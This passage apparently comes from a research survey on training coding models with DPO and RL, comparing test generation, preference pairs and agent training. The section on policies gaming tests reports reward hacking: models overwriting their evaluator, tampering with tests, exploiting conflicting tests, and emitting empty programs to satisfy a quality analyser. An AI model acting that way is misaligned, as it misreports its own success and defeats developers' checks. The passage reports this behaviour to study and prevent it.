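More tests also don't help much if they all check the same thing. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that the roughly 100 tests per problem in an existing collection were too similar, and replaced them with about 200 that were more varied.

### PLUM: preference learning from generated tests

Many programming tasks have no tests at all. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, generate them and then use DPO or KTO:

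1. GPT-4 writes a reference solution and a few tests for each task.
2. A filter removes the tests that GPT-4's own solution fails.
3. The policy writes 20 or more programs, and the filter removes those that don't run.
4. Programs that pass all the remaining tests count as good, and the others as bad. Tasks without a good program drop out.
5. The policy trains on random pairs with DPO, or on all the labelled programs with KTO.

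Between 42% and 64% of the generated solutions and tests passed the filter in step 2, depending on the source of the tasks. The filter checks only that GPT-4's solutions are consistent with its own tests. If a solution and its tests reflect the same misreading of the task, the filter keeps the wrong tests.

The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval, in per cent, for six models of about 7 billion parameters. The imitation column gives the scores after SFT on the programs that passed.

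| Model | Before | Imitation | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 83.5 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 75.4 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.5 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 76.8 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 72.6 | 60.4 | 71.3 | 73.8 |

DPO improved five of the six models, and KTO improved all six. KTO never did worse than DPO, perhaps because it could use every labelled program. Imperfect tests therefore still helped, at least on short functions. The experiment doesn't show how much better the models would have become with correct tests.

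### CodeDPO: programs and tests that rate each other

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, trust neither the programs nor the tests at the start. A language model writes 15 of each for every task, and each begins with a score of 1. A program then gains score from the tests it passes, and a test gains score from the programs that pass it:

$$\text{score}_{\text{new}}(c) = (1-d)\,\text{score}(c) + d \sum_{t \text{ passed by } c} \text{score}(t)$$

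Here $c$ is a program and $t$ is a test. The same rule applies to tests, with the roles swapped. The procedure resembles PageRank, which rates a web page by the pages that link to it. Zhang and colleagues set $d$ to 0.85 and repeat the update ten times.

Suppose the odd-numbers task has three programs and three tests, and the last test is wrong.

| Program | [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12 | [30, 13, 24, 321] gives 0 | [2, 1] gives 2 (wrong) | Score after two updates |
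|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3.42 |
| B (no check for odd numbers) | Pass | Fail | Pass | 2.70 |
| Always returns 0 | Fail | Pass | Fail | 1.72 |

Programs A and B each pass two tests, so counting passes would tie them. But only B passes the wrong test, so that test has little weight and A ranks higher.

The method depends on the programs making different mistakes. If a second copy of B replaces the program that always returns 0, B scores 4.15 after two updates while A still scores 3.42, so the preference pair is backwards. A model that often misreads a task in the same way would produce many such pairs.

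Zhang and colleagues built 93,000 correctness pairs this way, plus a smaller set for speed, at a total cost of about $80. After SFT and DPO on these pairs, a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model scored 83.5% on HumanEval. The programs came from a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, so the pairs weren't on-policy. The loss included a likelihood term, which may have limited the damage from that mismatch.

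### DSTC: pairs of code joined with tests

In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the policy write both the programs and the tests. They illustrate the risk of this with another team's published dataset, built from self-generated code and tests. A much larger model judged only 48% of the dataset's responses correct.

For the chosen side of each DPO pair, DSTC takes the program that passes the most tests and appends the hardest test it passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass. For the rejected side, it takes the easiest test that at least one program fails and appends it to the weakest program that fails it.

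Joining them makes the label more reliable in one respect. Even if a test is wrong, the chosen program does pass its test and the rejected program does fail its own. But a program and its test can agree and both be wrong. In the example above, A and B tie for the most passes. If the tie goes to B, its hardest test is the wrong one, and DPO trains the model to prefer a wrong program with a matching wrong test.

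Liu and colleagues report higher pass@1 on HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench for a 15-billion-parameter model, and gains for a 33-billion-parameter model. Unlike PLUM, their method doesn't need a stronger model to write the tests.

### When the policy games the tests

An agent that can edit files may hack its reward by tampering with the tests or the program that scores it, as well as by writing a wrong program that happens to pass. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator. By the end, it overwrote the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of problems properly. Penalising attempts whose internal activity resembled the shortcut reduced overwriting to 24.9% of attempts and raised the share of problems solved properly to 12.0%.

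Access alone doesn't always lead to hacking. In another study from the survey, two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests during RL, and at the peak they did so in 80% to 90% of attempts. The researchers also fine-tuned six models on another model's records before RL. Only 1.2% of the records contained hacking, yet two of the six were hacking within 100 RL steps, and their real performance collapsed.

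These results show a policy finding a flaw and using it more and more, which the studies of ordinary test gaps did not show. Tampering works on every task, as the planted word "python" did. Tampering is also easier to prevent than a missing test case, because the developer can keep the tests and the scoring program out of the agent's reach. In one set of agent tasks, closing loopholes in the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate.

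Agents can also game tests that they cannot change. ImpossibleBench, which Zhang and colleagues cite in their SWE-Gym paper, measures this with tests that conflict with the task description. An agent can pass these tests only by departing from the description, and coding agents do exploit them this way.

None of these studies trains DPO and RL on the same gameable tests. Offline DPO should be less likely to discover a hack because it tests fewer programs and doesn't sample again after each update, but this has not been measured directly. Online DPO loses this protection. Offline DPO may lose it too if some of its chosen programs already game the tests, since two models started hacking after fine-tuning on records that contained only a small share of it.

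## Which method suits code qualities that tests do not measure?

Two programs that pass the same tests can still differ in speed, security, readability and how well they fit the request. In the one direct comparison on speed, GRPO did better than DPO. Similar comparisons are hard to find for readability or security. In the most detailed study of DPO on these qualities, SFT produced most of the gain.

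### Six qualities, labelled by software

Yin and colleagues trained models on six "human coding preferences", meaning qualities that people want in code. They set aside 500 APPS problems for testing. For another 4,500, they collected solutions from the dataset and from three models of 32 to 34 billion parameters, then used software rather than human labellers to choose the preference pairs.

| Quality | Chosen and rejected programs | Pairs |
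|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Highest and lowest test scores, with more weight on tests that few programs pass | 3,868 |
| Security | Without and with an injected vulnerability | 3,145 |
| Code smells (signs of poor design) | Without and with a warning from the checking tool Pylint | 9,077 |
| Efficiency | Fewest and most processor instructions | 3,358 |
| Complexity | Fewest and most independent paths through the code | 3,392 |
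| Conciseness | Fewest and most tokens | 3,349 |

They argue that SFT should be enough for the first three qualities, because a tool can confirm that a program passes every test or has no warnings. The fastest or shortest program, however, may be one that nobody has written yet, so imitating the best known program could limit the model. DPO can raise the probability of programs outside the data, some of which might be better. They therefore expected SFT followed by DPO to work best for efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

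The table shows percentages averaged over six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Correctness is pass@5, and security is the score on a separate benchmark. Each of the other rows gives the share of test-passing programs that have that quality. A program counts as efficient, simple or concise if it beats the APPS solution on that measure.

| Quality | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
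| Correctness | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Security | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| No code smells | 81.4 | 93.4 | 81.4 | 92.2 | 96.4 |
| Efficiency | 69.9 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| Complexity | 29.1 | 97.8 | 55.6 | 98.1 | 98.9 |
| Conciseness | 47.3 | 92.6 | 52.1 | 96.0 | 96.7 |

DPO alone did much worse than SFT on every quality. Part of the reason may be that people and larger models, rather than the model being trained, wrote the programs in the preference pairs. Adding DPO after SFT improved efficiency by 2.6 points and conciseness by 3.4, but barely improved complexity, which fits the prediction fairly well.

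The evidence for the prediction is weaker on a stricter measure, the chance that at least one of five programs both passes the tests and has the quality. On average, SFT scored 12.8% for efficiency, 15.1% for complexity and 11.6% for conciseness. SFT followed by DPO scored 12.5%, 14.1% and 12.0% on the same qualities. DPO made the passing programs somewhat better, but it didn't clearly help the model produce programs that were both correct and good.

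On the stricter measure, APO, the combined SFT and DPO loss described earlier, scored higher than SFT followed by DPO on all three qualities, with 13.4%, 14.5% and 12.6%. It also took 219 minutes on the correctness task, compared with 344 for the two stages. SFT alone took 122 minutes and gave better correctness. Yin and colleagues did not train any model with RL, so their results don't show how RL compares with these methods.

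Labelling programs with software takes little effort and gives consistent results, but a model can learn to improve the score instead of the quality it is meant to measure. The programs chosen for low complexity had an average complexity score of 0.55, even though any function scores at least 1 because it has at least one path. Many of these programs must have scored zero, probably because the tool scores functions and classes and they had none. The model may have learned to write scripts without functions or classes.

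Ten professional engineers compared 702 of the trained models' programs with APPS solutions. Their judgements matched the software's results 94.6% of the time for complexity and 96.0% for conciseness. However, they judged only whether a program was simpler or shorter, not whether they would rather work with it.

### How well people label code

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately people pick the better of two code samples, using pairs with a known answer, in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair by majority vote. The table compares their accuracy with that of the best language model on each quality, in per cent.

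| Quality | Pairs | Developers | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9 | 68.9 |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Security | 207 | 59.7 | 99.5 |

The developers did best on correctness, where tests can usually replace them. On security they rated 73.9% of the pairs as equally secure, and each tie counted as half right. They weren't aware how poorly they were doing, since they reported very high confidence more often on security than on efficiency. The models' near-perfect security score may overstate their ability, because GPT-4o wrote the secure version of each program and its repairs may be easy to recognise. All the models date from 2024, so their scores, especially on correctness, are weak evidence of how well current judges perform.

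Each pair took 23.4 minutes of developers' time, which cost about $6.10 even at California's minimum wage. At that price, the 12,000 pairs for offline DPO in the earlier cost estimate would cost about $73,000. The 102,400 pairs for online DPO would cost about $625,000 and take 40,000 hours, and training would have to wait for each batch of labels. Direct human labels are therefore practical only for offline training. Online DPO and RL need a reward model or a model judge instead.

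### When both programs work

People's ratings should be most useful when both programs are correct and the choice is a matter of taste, although tastes differ. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 73 experts on 2,944 pairs of Python programs meant to work equally well. The programs in a pair differed in commenting, modularity, readability or complexity, and three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B".

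Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with an expected 1.94 if both had picked a point at random. The experts agreed most on readability, where the average difference was 1.49, and hardly at all on commenting, where it was 1.93.

Disagreement of this kind limits what DPO can learn. Suppose half the annotators prefer heavily commented code and the other half sparse comments. The DPO loss is then lowest when the margin is zero, so the best policy keeps the reference model's commenting style. A reward model trained on the same labels would score both styles equally, so RL would favour neither. More labels wouldn't help either method unless the model also received information about whose preferences to follow.

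Model judges are cheaper than human judges but can be inconsistent. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two styles, first from a description and then from code. GPT-5-mini chose the program that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Qwen3-8B always chose the option in the same position, so its preference changed every time the researchers swapped the order. A developer who uses a model judge to label pairs should at least present each pair in both orders and discard those with conflicting answers.

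### Preferences as instructions

If tastes differ, users can state theirs in the request. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 instructions that software can check, such as limiting lines to 79 characters or functions to a few branches. Each check gives a pass or a fail, so developers could use it like a test, as a reward for RL or a label for DPO. The researchers evaluated existing models but did not train any.

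When a prompt contained five instructions, the best of 31 models followed all of them on only 46.8% of practical programming tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the models' scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its coding section has more than 800,000 votes. A weighted mix of the correctness and instruction-following scores matched the ratings better than either score alone. For practical tasks, the best mix gave instruction following between 40% and 70% of the weight. This is a correlation across models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show which of two working programs people would choose.

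### Speed as a reward

RL suits speed better than readability because a machine can measure the speed of every new program. Du and colleagues scored each program by the share of human solutions it matched or beat on running time. After four rounds of improvement, the average scores were 26.6% for SFT, 28.5% for DPO and 40.8% for GRPO. The results for memory use were similar.

Part of GRPO's lead comes from passing more tests. If failed programs counted as zero, as the low scores suggest, the GRPO model's passing programs matched or beat about 72% of human solutions, compared with 55% for both SFT and DPO. The comparison is fairer for speed than for correctness, because the DPO pairs ranked programs by efficiency, but GRPO still started from a model trained on Gemini's reasoning. After eight rounds, the GRPO model's program was faster than every human solution on 8.0% of tasks but slower than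 all of them on 7.3%.

*Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mikasa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write fast matrix multiplication code for a supercomputer. A correct program's reward was its measured speed in GFLOPS (billions of arithmetic operations per second). Failures scored from −10 for a wrong result to −100 for code in the wrong format.

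In the researchers' second experiment, the system fed earlier programs back to the model to improve or repair, so some gains could come from search alone. They therefore repeated each run with learning switched off. The table shows the speed of the fastest program in each run, in GFLOPS.

| Compiler optimisation | Search only | Search and learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 127 |
| Basic | 474 | 549 |
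| Aggressive | 392 | 463 |

Learning helped in all three settings, and the best program avoided an unnecessary memory access that the untrained model had copied from common library code. But with only one best program per run, the smaller gains could be luck. The task was also very narrow. Every run used 256 by 256 matrices, and many programs relied on sizes that divide evenly into blocks.

Offline DPO, which trains on data collected in advance, can learn from measured speed. For CodeDPO, Zhang and colleagues timed programs on tests that the top-ranked program passed, and used the results to build 21,000 pairs of faster and slower programs. Mikasa and colleagues rejected DPO because it relies on data collected in advance, but their objection does not apply to online DPO, which could measure new programs and pair a fast one with a slow one.

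Raw speed also makes an awkward reward for GRPO. Suppose a group contains three correct programs and one wrong one.

| Program | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 GFLOPS | 500 | +1.73 |
| Correct, 30 GFLOPS | 30 | −0.50 |
| Correct, 20 GFLOPS | 20 | −0.54 |
| Wrong result | −10 | −0.69 |

The update penalises the slow correct programs almost as much as the wrong one. Du and colleagues avoid such extremes by compressing the speed reward, which can't exceed about 0.76 before weighting, and adding a separate reward for correctness.

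### Mixing tests with other rewards

Rewarding code quality alone can lead to reward hacking. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of 124 studies, describes REAL, which uses RL to train models on scores from program analysis. When the reward covered only code quality, the model produced empty programs or programs containing only comments, which gave the analyser nothing to flag.

Adding a test reward helps, but the effect depends on how it is combined with the quality score. This example for the odd-numbers task uses invented quality scores and a reward of 1 for passing the tests.

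| Program | Quality | Tests plus quality | Quality counted only after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (correct) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Clumsy but correct loop | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Program B (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Empty file | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If a group contains only program B and empty files, the simple sum reinforces the empty files. The conditional reward gives every program in the group zero, so the policy doesn't change. Unlike a plain test reward, it can also train on groups in which every program passes. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends this arrangement for preference rewards and cites Posterior-GRPO as an example, which rewards good reasoning only when the program works. For DPO, the equivalent is to build quality pairs only from programs that pass, as Yin and colleagues did for efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

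A learned model can supply the quality score instead of an analyser, as *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) does for security. A model judge can also score each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,000 programming problems. An ordinary rubric reward failed to beat DAPO on two of four benchmarks. Scoring each reasoning step separately added 0.2 to 1.5 points over the ordinary rubric. All these results are pass rates, so they don't show whether rubrics make code more readable.

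There is little evidence from elsewhere either. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that used a reward model for readability in RL and then measured readability independently. Independent measurement is important because a judge's score can stay high while the programs get worse, as *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) warns. Before relying on a judge, a developer can damage some good programs on purpose and check that their scores fall.

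### Does training for correctness harm the other qualities?

Training a model to improve one quality of its code could worsen others, but few researchers have checked. Only 15 of the 124 studies in one review measured any quality besides the ones they were trying to improve. *RLPF* (2026), which proposes rewarding models for faster code, argues that training on correctness alone doesn't teach a model to prefer faster programs, but this doesn't mean that the programs get slower. Ouyang and colleagues warn that models trained to pass tests may write insecure code, but they did not measure security.

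RL with a test-based reward could harm code qualities that the tests do not measure, because all passing programs get the same reward. If the policy passes more often when it writes long, repetitive code, RL will reinforce that style. A KL penalty would slow this drift, but many recent recipes leave it out. DPO on pass-fail pairs can reinforce the same style, because any style that is more common in passing programs is also more common in the chosen ones.

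The evidence is clearer that pursuing other qualities can harm correctness. In REAL, rewarding only quality made programs safer but less functional. The review also describes a project where repeated security fixes produced overcomplicated programs, and training on them made the model less useful. Zhong and colleagues found that even without training, adding five style instructions to a prompt lowered pass@1 by about 6% in relative terms.

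Developers can check for damage in either direction with little extra work. The tools that Yin and colleagues used to choose preference pairs can also score a model's passing programs before and after training, on problems that both versions solve.

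## How do recent coding models and agents combine the two?

Some developers of open models apply DPO and RL to the same model in turn, some apply them to different models, and some have dropped DPO. *Tülu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describe models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a family of 8-billion-parameter code models from ByteDance, one trained with DPO and another with RL. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that goes through SFT and a long series of RL stages.

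| Model | Year | Stages after pretraining | Source of the DPO labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | SFT and DPO, over several rounds | Human comparisons |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, RL | A language model as judge |
| Seed-Coder Instruct | 2025 | SFT, DPO | Tests |
| Seed-Coder Reasoning | 2025 | Short SFT, RL | No DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RL | A strong model against a weak one |
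| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2026 | SFT, two RL stages, distillation, four more RL stages | No DPO |

Meta built Llama 3 before large-scale RL on test results became common, and chose DPO over PPO partly to save compute. It ran generated programs against tests mainly to select and repair examples for SFT.

### Different methods for different models

Seed-Coder Instruct answers directly, while Seed-Coder Reasoning writes out a long chain of reasoning before its program. The developers trained the instruct model on about 3 million SFT examples and then on about 20,000 preference pairs from hard tasks. They sampled hundreds of responses for each task and ran them against generated tests. Sampling this many makes hard tasks usable because a preference pair needs one response that passes and one that fails. At a pass rate of 0.005, the chance of getting both rises from 4% with eight responses to 78%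 with 300.

The final instruct model solved 24.7% of recent LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 17.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Without a score for the model after SFT but before DPO, we can't tell how much DPO improved it.

For the reasoning model, the developers fine-tuned the base model on only a few thousand reasoning examples, to leave it room to explore, and then used GRPO with no KL penalty. The instruct model scored higher after the same fine-tuning, but during RL it often fell back into the patterns of its SFT data and ended up worse.

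The developers needed an unusual filter for easy tasks because the reward also covered the format of the response. If every program in a group is correct but one response has a format error, the rewards differ and GRPO still updates the model, even though it has nothing left to learn about programming from that task. They removed these groups, along with tasks that the model solved more than 87.5% of the time.

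### DPO as preparation for RL

For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs without running tests. The chosen response to each prompt came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. About 23,000 of the 200,000 prompts were about coding.

Olmo 3 uses DPO because more SFT on the larger Qwen3 model's responses made the model worse. The same responses became useful when DPO contrasted them with much weaker ones. This method, called delta learning, relies more on the difference in quality between the two responses than on the quality of either.

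This seems to conflict with the evidence that DPO works best on a model's own samples. One possible explanation is that much of the SFT data for code came from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, so the style of the chosen responses was already familiar to the model being trained. Both responses in a pair also came from the same model family, so style is a weaker clue to which one was chosen than when a human solution is paired with a model's program.

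The RL stage used a variant of GRPO on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's percentage scores after each stage, averaged over three runs. IFEval tests instruction following.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| MBPP+ | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
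| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

On LiveCodeBench, nearly all of the gain after SFT came from DPO. RL helped much more with instruction following. These results don't compare the two methods fairly, because RL came last, may have had fewer easy gains left, and had to improve four kinds of task at once. Ettinger and colleagues consider the stages complementary and say DPO prepares the model for RL. The RL stage may also have been too short to show its full effect. They first trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 750 RL steps, then continued to 2,300 for a later release, and its performance was still rising when they stopped.

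DPO has another role in Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning. The preference pairs favour brevity, which tests don't measure. RL then improves other skills while the answers stay short.

### Replacing DPO with more RL

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are active for each token. Its developers use RL even to train on human preferences, which DPO was designed for. A reward model compares every pair of responses in a group, and GRPO uses the combined scores to train Nemotron-Cascade 2.

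Yang and colleagues use a KL penalty with a weight of 0.03 when the reward model scores chat responses, to protect the trained model's other abilities, and leave it out of most other stages. This fits the earlier argument that the penalty matters more when the reward comes from a learned model.

The stages are ordered to limit forgetting. RL on instruction following comes first because it can make chat responses worse. The later stage of training on human preferences restores their quality with little harm to instruction following.

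Between the RL stages, the developers use on-policy distillation to recover lost skills. The model in training writes a response, and a teacher model rates each token with the advantage

$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The teachers are earlier versions of the same model, each strong in one area. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69; if the probabilities are swapped, it is −0.69. Like RL, this method trains on fresh samples, but it assigns credit to each token separately and needs no tests. On 30 competition mathematics problems, it raised the score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps.

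The coding stage uses only 3,500 problems. Yang and colleagues removed every problem that GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, solved in all eight attempts. For each remaining problem, the policy writes 16 responses, each containing reasoning and a program and running up to 118,000 tokens. Each program gets an all-or-nothing reward. Testing the 2,048 programs from one training step took about 7 minutes on 384 processor cores.

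### What developers of closed models don't publish

The leading commercial models are missing from this comparison because their developers don't publish full training recipes. In *SWE-Master*, an open project for training software agents, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) complain that developers of closed systems hide how they build their data and optimise their agents. A high benchmark score for such a system doesn't show whether its developers used DPO, at what stage, or how much RL contributed.

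### Training agents that edit repositories

A coding agent works on an issue over many turns, and its actions and the environment's outputs form a trajectory. SWE-Master allows up to 150 turns, but the tests give only one result at the end. If an agent finds the right file in turn 10 and breaks another function in turn 90, GRPO gives both actions the same negative advantage.

Each trajectory also needs a working copy of the repository. Song and colleagues spread about 13,000 Docker images over several machines. Containers sometimes failed to start for reasons unrelated to the model, so the researchers excluded those trajectories from the update to avoid penalising the policy for hardware faults.

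Groups with mixed results are also harder to get. In the datasets that Song and colleagues examined, most issues were solved either in every attempt or in none. Song and colleagues generate four trajectories per issue during RL, while Yang and colleagues generate 64. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of a mixed group is 19% with four trajectories and 96% with 64.

### EntroPO: preference pairs of whole trajectories

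Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, avoid generating trajectories throughout training. Their method, EntroPO, trains offline on stored trajectories and has a DPO form and a KTO form. In the DPO form, a trajectory $\tau^+$ whose final patch passes the tests is paired with a trajectory $\tau^-$ for the same issue that fails. The loss is

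$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\zeta\big[\ell(\tau^+) - \ell(\tau^-)\big]\Big), \qquad \ell(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)^{\gamma/\zeta}}$$

where $a_h$ is the agent's action in turn $h$ and $s_h$ is everything that came before it. The sum includes only the agent's actions, because the model doesn't generate the environment's replies. The weight γ plays the role of β in DPO, and $\zeta = \gamma + \lambda$, where λ is the weight of a reward for entropy. With λ = 0, this is ordinary DPO applied to a whole trajectory. Yu and colleagues use γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

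The entropy term changes the best policy to

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)^{\gamma/\zeta}\, e^{r(x,\tau)/\zeta}$$

When λ is positive, the exponent on the reference probability is below 1, which brings the probabilities of common and rare solutions closer together. Suppose an issue has two correct fixes and one wrong one, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The table shows the best policy for γ = 0.1.

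| | Common correct fix | Rare correct fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16% | 1% | 83% |
| No entropy term (λ = 0) | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.02% |
| EntroPO's setting (λ = 0.01) | 92.5% | 7.4% | 0.05% |
| Stronger entropy term (λ = 0.1) | 79.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% |

Without the entropy term, the common fix stays 16 times as likely as the rare one. With λ = 0.01 the ratio falls to 12.4, and with λ = 0.1 it falls to 4, but wrong fixes become more common.

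This result shows only that plain DPO doesn't correct a lack of variety already present in the reference model, though Yu and colleagues use it to explain why plain DPO loses variety. Any further loss during training must have other causes, such as labels that are always certain or the squeezing of probability onto likely tokens.

Their measurements show a difference in practice. They ran a 4-billion-parameter model ten times on each issue and compared its internal states at the end of each trajectory. The average similarity was 0.91 after plain DPO and 0.86 after EntroPO's DPO form, where 1 would mean the states always pointed in the same direction. Raising the sampling temperature didn't replace the entropy term. Plain KTO didn't match EntroPO at any temperature tested, and it got worse above 0.9.

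### EntroPO with one attempt and with sixteen

The models were first trained with SFT on successful trajectories from GLM-4.5, a stronger model. The preference data combined trajectories from GLM-4.5 and the fine-tuned model. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Attempts | SFT | EntroPO, DPO form | EntroPO, KTO form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
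| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| | Best of 16 | – | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| | Best of 16 | – | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| | Best of 16 | – | 57.7 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion) | 1 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| | Best of 16 | – | 57.5 | 58.7 |

EntroPO improved on SFT for all four models with a single attempt, although the gain was only 1 to 2 points for the largest model. Yu and colleagues also compared EntroPO with plain multi-turn DPO and KTO on Qwen3-Coder-30B. Both methods beat SFT, and EntroPO beat both with one attempt. Its lead grew with more attempts, as expected if it produces more varied trajectories.

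The scores for 16 attempts also depend on how the system chooses among them. It discards unfinished trajectories, those that fail regression tests and those that a separate model rates as almost certainly wrong. On SWE-bench Verified it then picks the longest remaining trajectory. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-issue subset of the original benchmark, it picks the shortest, because some issue descriptions there are misleading. Picking the shortest gave 49.2% on Lite, compared with 47.3% for the longest and 47.1% for a random choice. A developer with a new repository wouldn't know in advance which rule to use, so the best-of-16 scores may be slightly optimistic.

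### Unfinished work in SWE-Master

Song and colleagues start with SFT on successful trajectories from two stronger models, then apply RL with tests in real repositories. Their version of GRPO uses RLOO's advantages and has no KL penalty.

Early in RL, about 20% of trajectories ran out of turns or tokens before the agent submitted a patch. The agent often kept writing and revising its own tests. These trajectories earned no reward, although 24.3% had already resolved the issue. Average reward fell and training eventually collapsed.

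When an agent ran out of turns before submitting a fix, the researchers automatically submitted the current state of the repository and gave half the normal reward if it passed. Suppose one of four trajectories submits a correct fix, one contains a correct fix but runs out of turns, and two are wrong. The second trajectory earns half as much reward as the first.

| Trajectory | Advantage without automatic submission | Advantage with it |
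|---|---|---|
| Correct and submitted | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Correct but out of turns | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Wrong (each) | −0.33 | −0.50 |

Automatic submission turns the penalty for the unfinished correct fix into a small reward, while finishing on time still earns more.

On SWE-bench Verified, RL raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 57.8% to 61.4% (18 more issues out of 500) and a 4-billion-parameter one from 27.6% to 33.4% (29 more). Most of the larger model's ability came from SFT, since it had solved fewer than 10% of issues before any of this training. Entropy fell steadily during RL but didn't collapse. When a second model chose the best of eight attempts, the larger model reached 70.8%.

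### Small gains from repair training in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Yang and colleagues train software skills in two steps. In the first, the model receives the relevant files and writes a repair directly, without working through the repository as an agent. Most of these tasks have no working environment for tests, so GPT-OSS-120B scores the repairs. This step raised the model's score as an agent on SWE-bench Verified from 49.8% to 50.8%. Adding similar repair examples to the SFT data had given the same one-point gain, from 48.9% to 49.9%.

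In the second step, the model works as an agent and its reward comes from tests. The finished model scored 50.2%, which shows no sign of a large gain from this step, though the earlier figures may come from a different version of the model. Nemotron-Cascade 2 does much better on contest problems, solving 87.2% of a recent LiveCodeBench set. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model needs stronger RL for agents.

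### SWE-RM: adding a learned reward to the tests

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that reads a whole trajectory and estimates the probability that it resolves the issue. They add this score, between 0 and 1, to a reward based on tests:

| Outcome | Reward from the outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves the issue | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Finishes without resolving it | 0 | 0 to 1 |
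| Doesn't finish | −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A trajectory that passes the tests never scores below one that fails them, whatever score the reward model gives. When trajectories all pass or all fail, the reward model can still rank them.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues after RL with the combined reward, compared with 51.8% after RL with tests alone. The combined reward also gave the highest scores on four other agent benchmarks. The table shows the results for two of them, in per cent.

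| Reward for RL | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 21.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone performed about as well as tests alone on these two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress at first but weaker results later, probably because nothing corrected its errors. These results support using a learned reward alongside tests more than in place of them.

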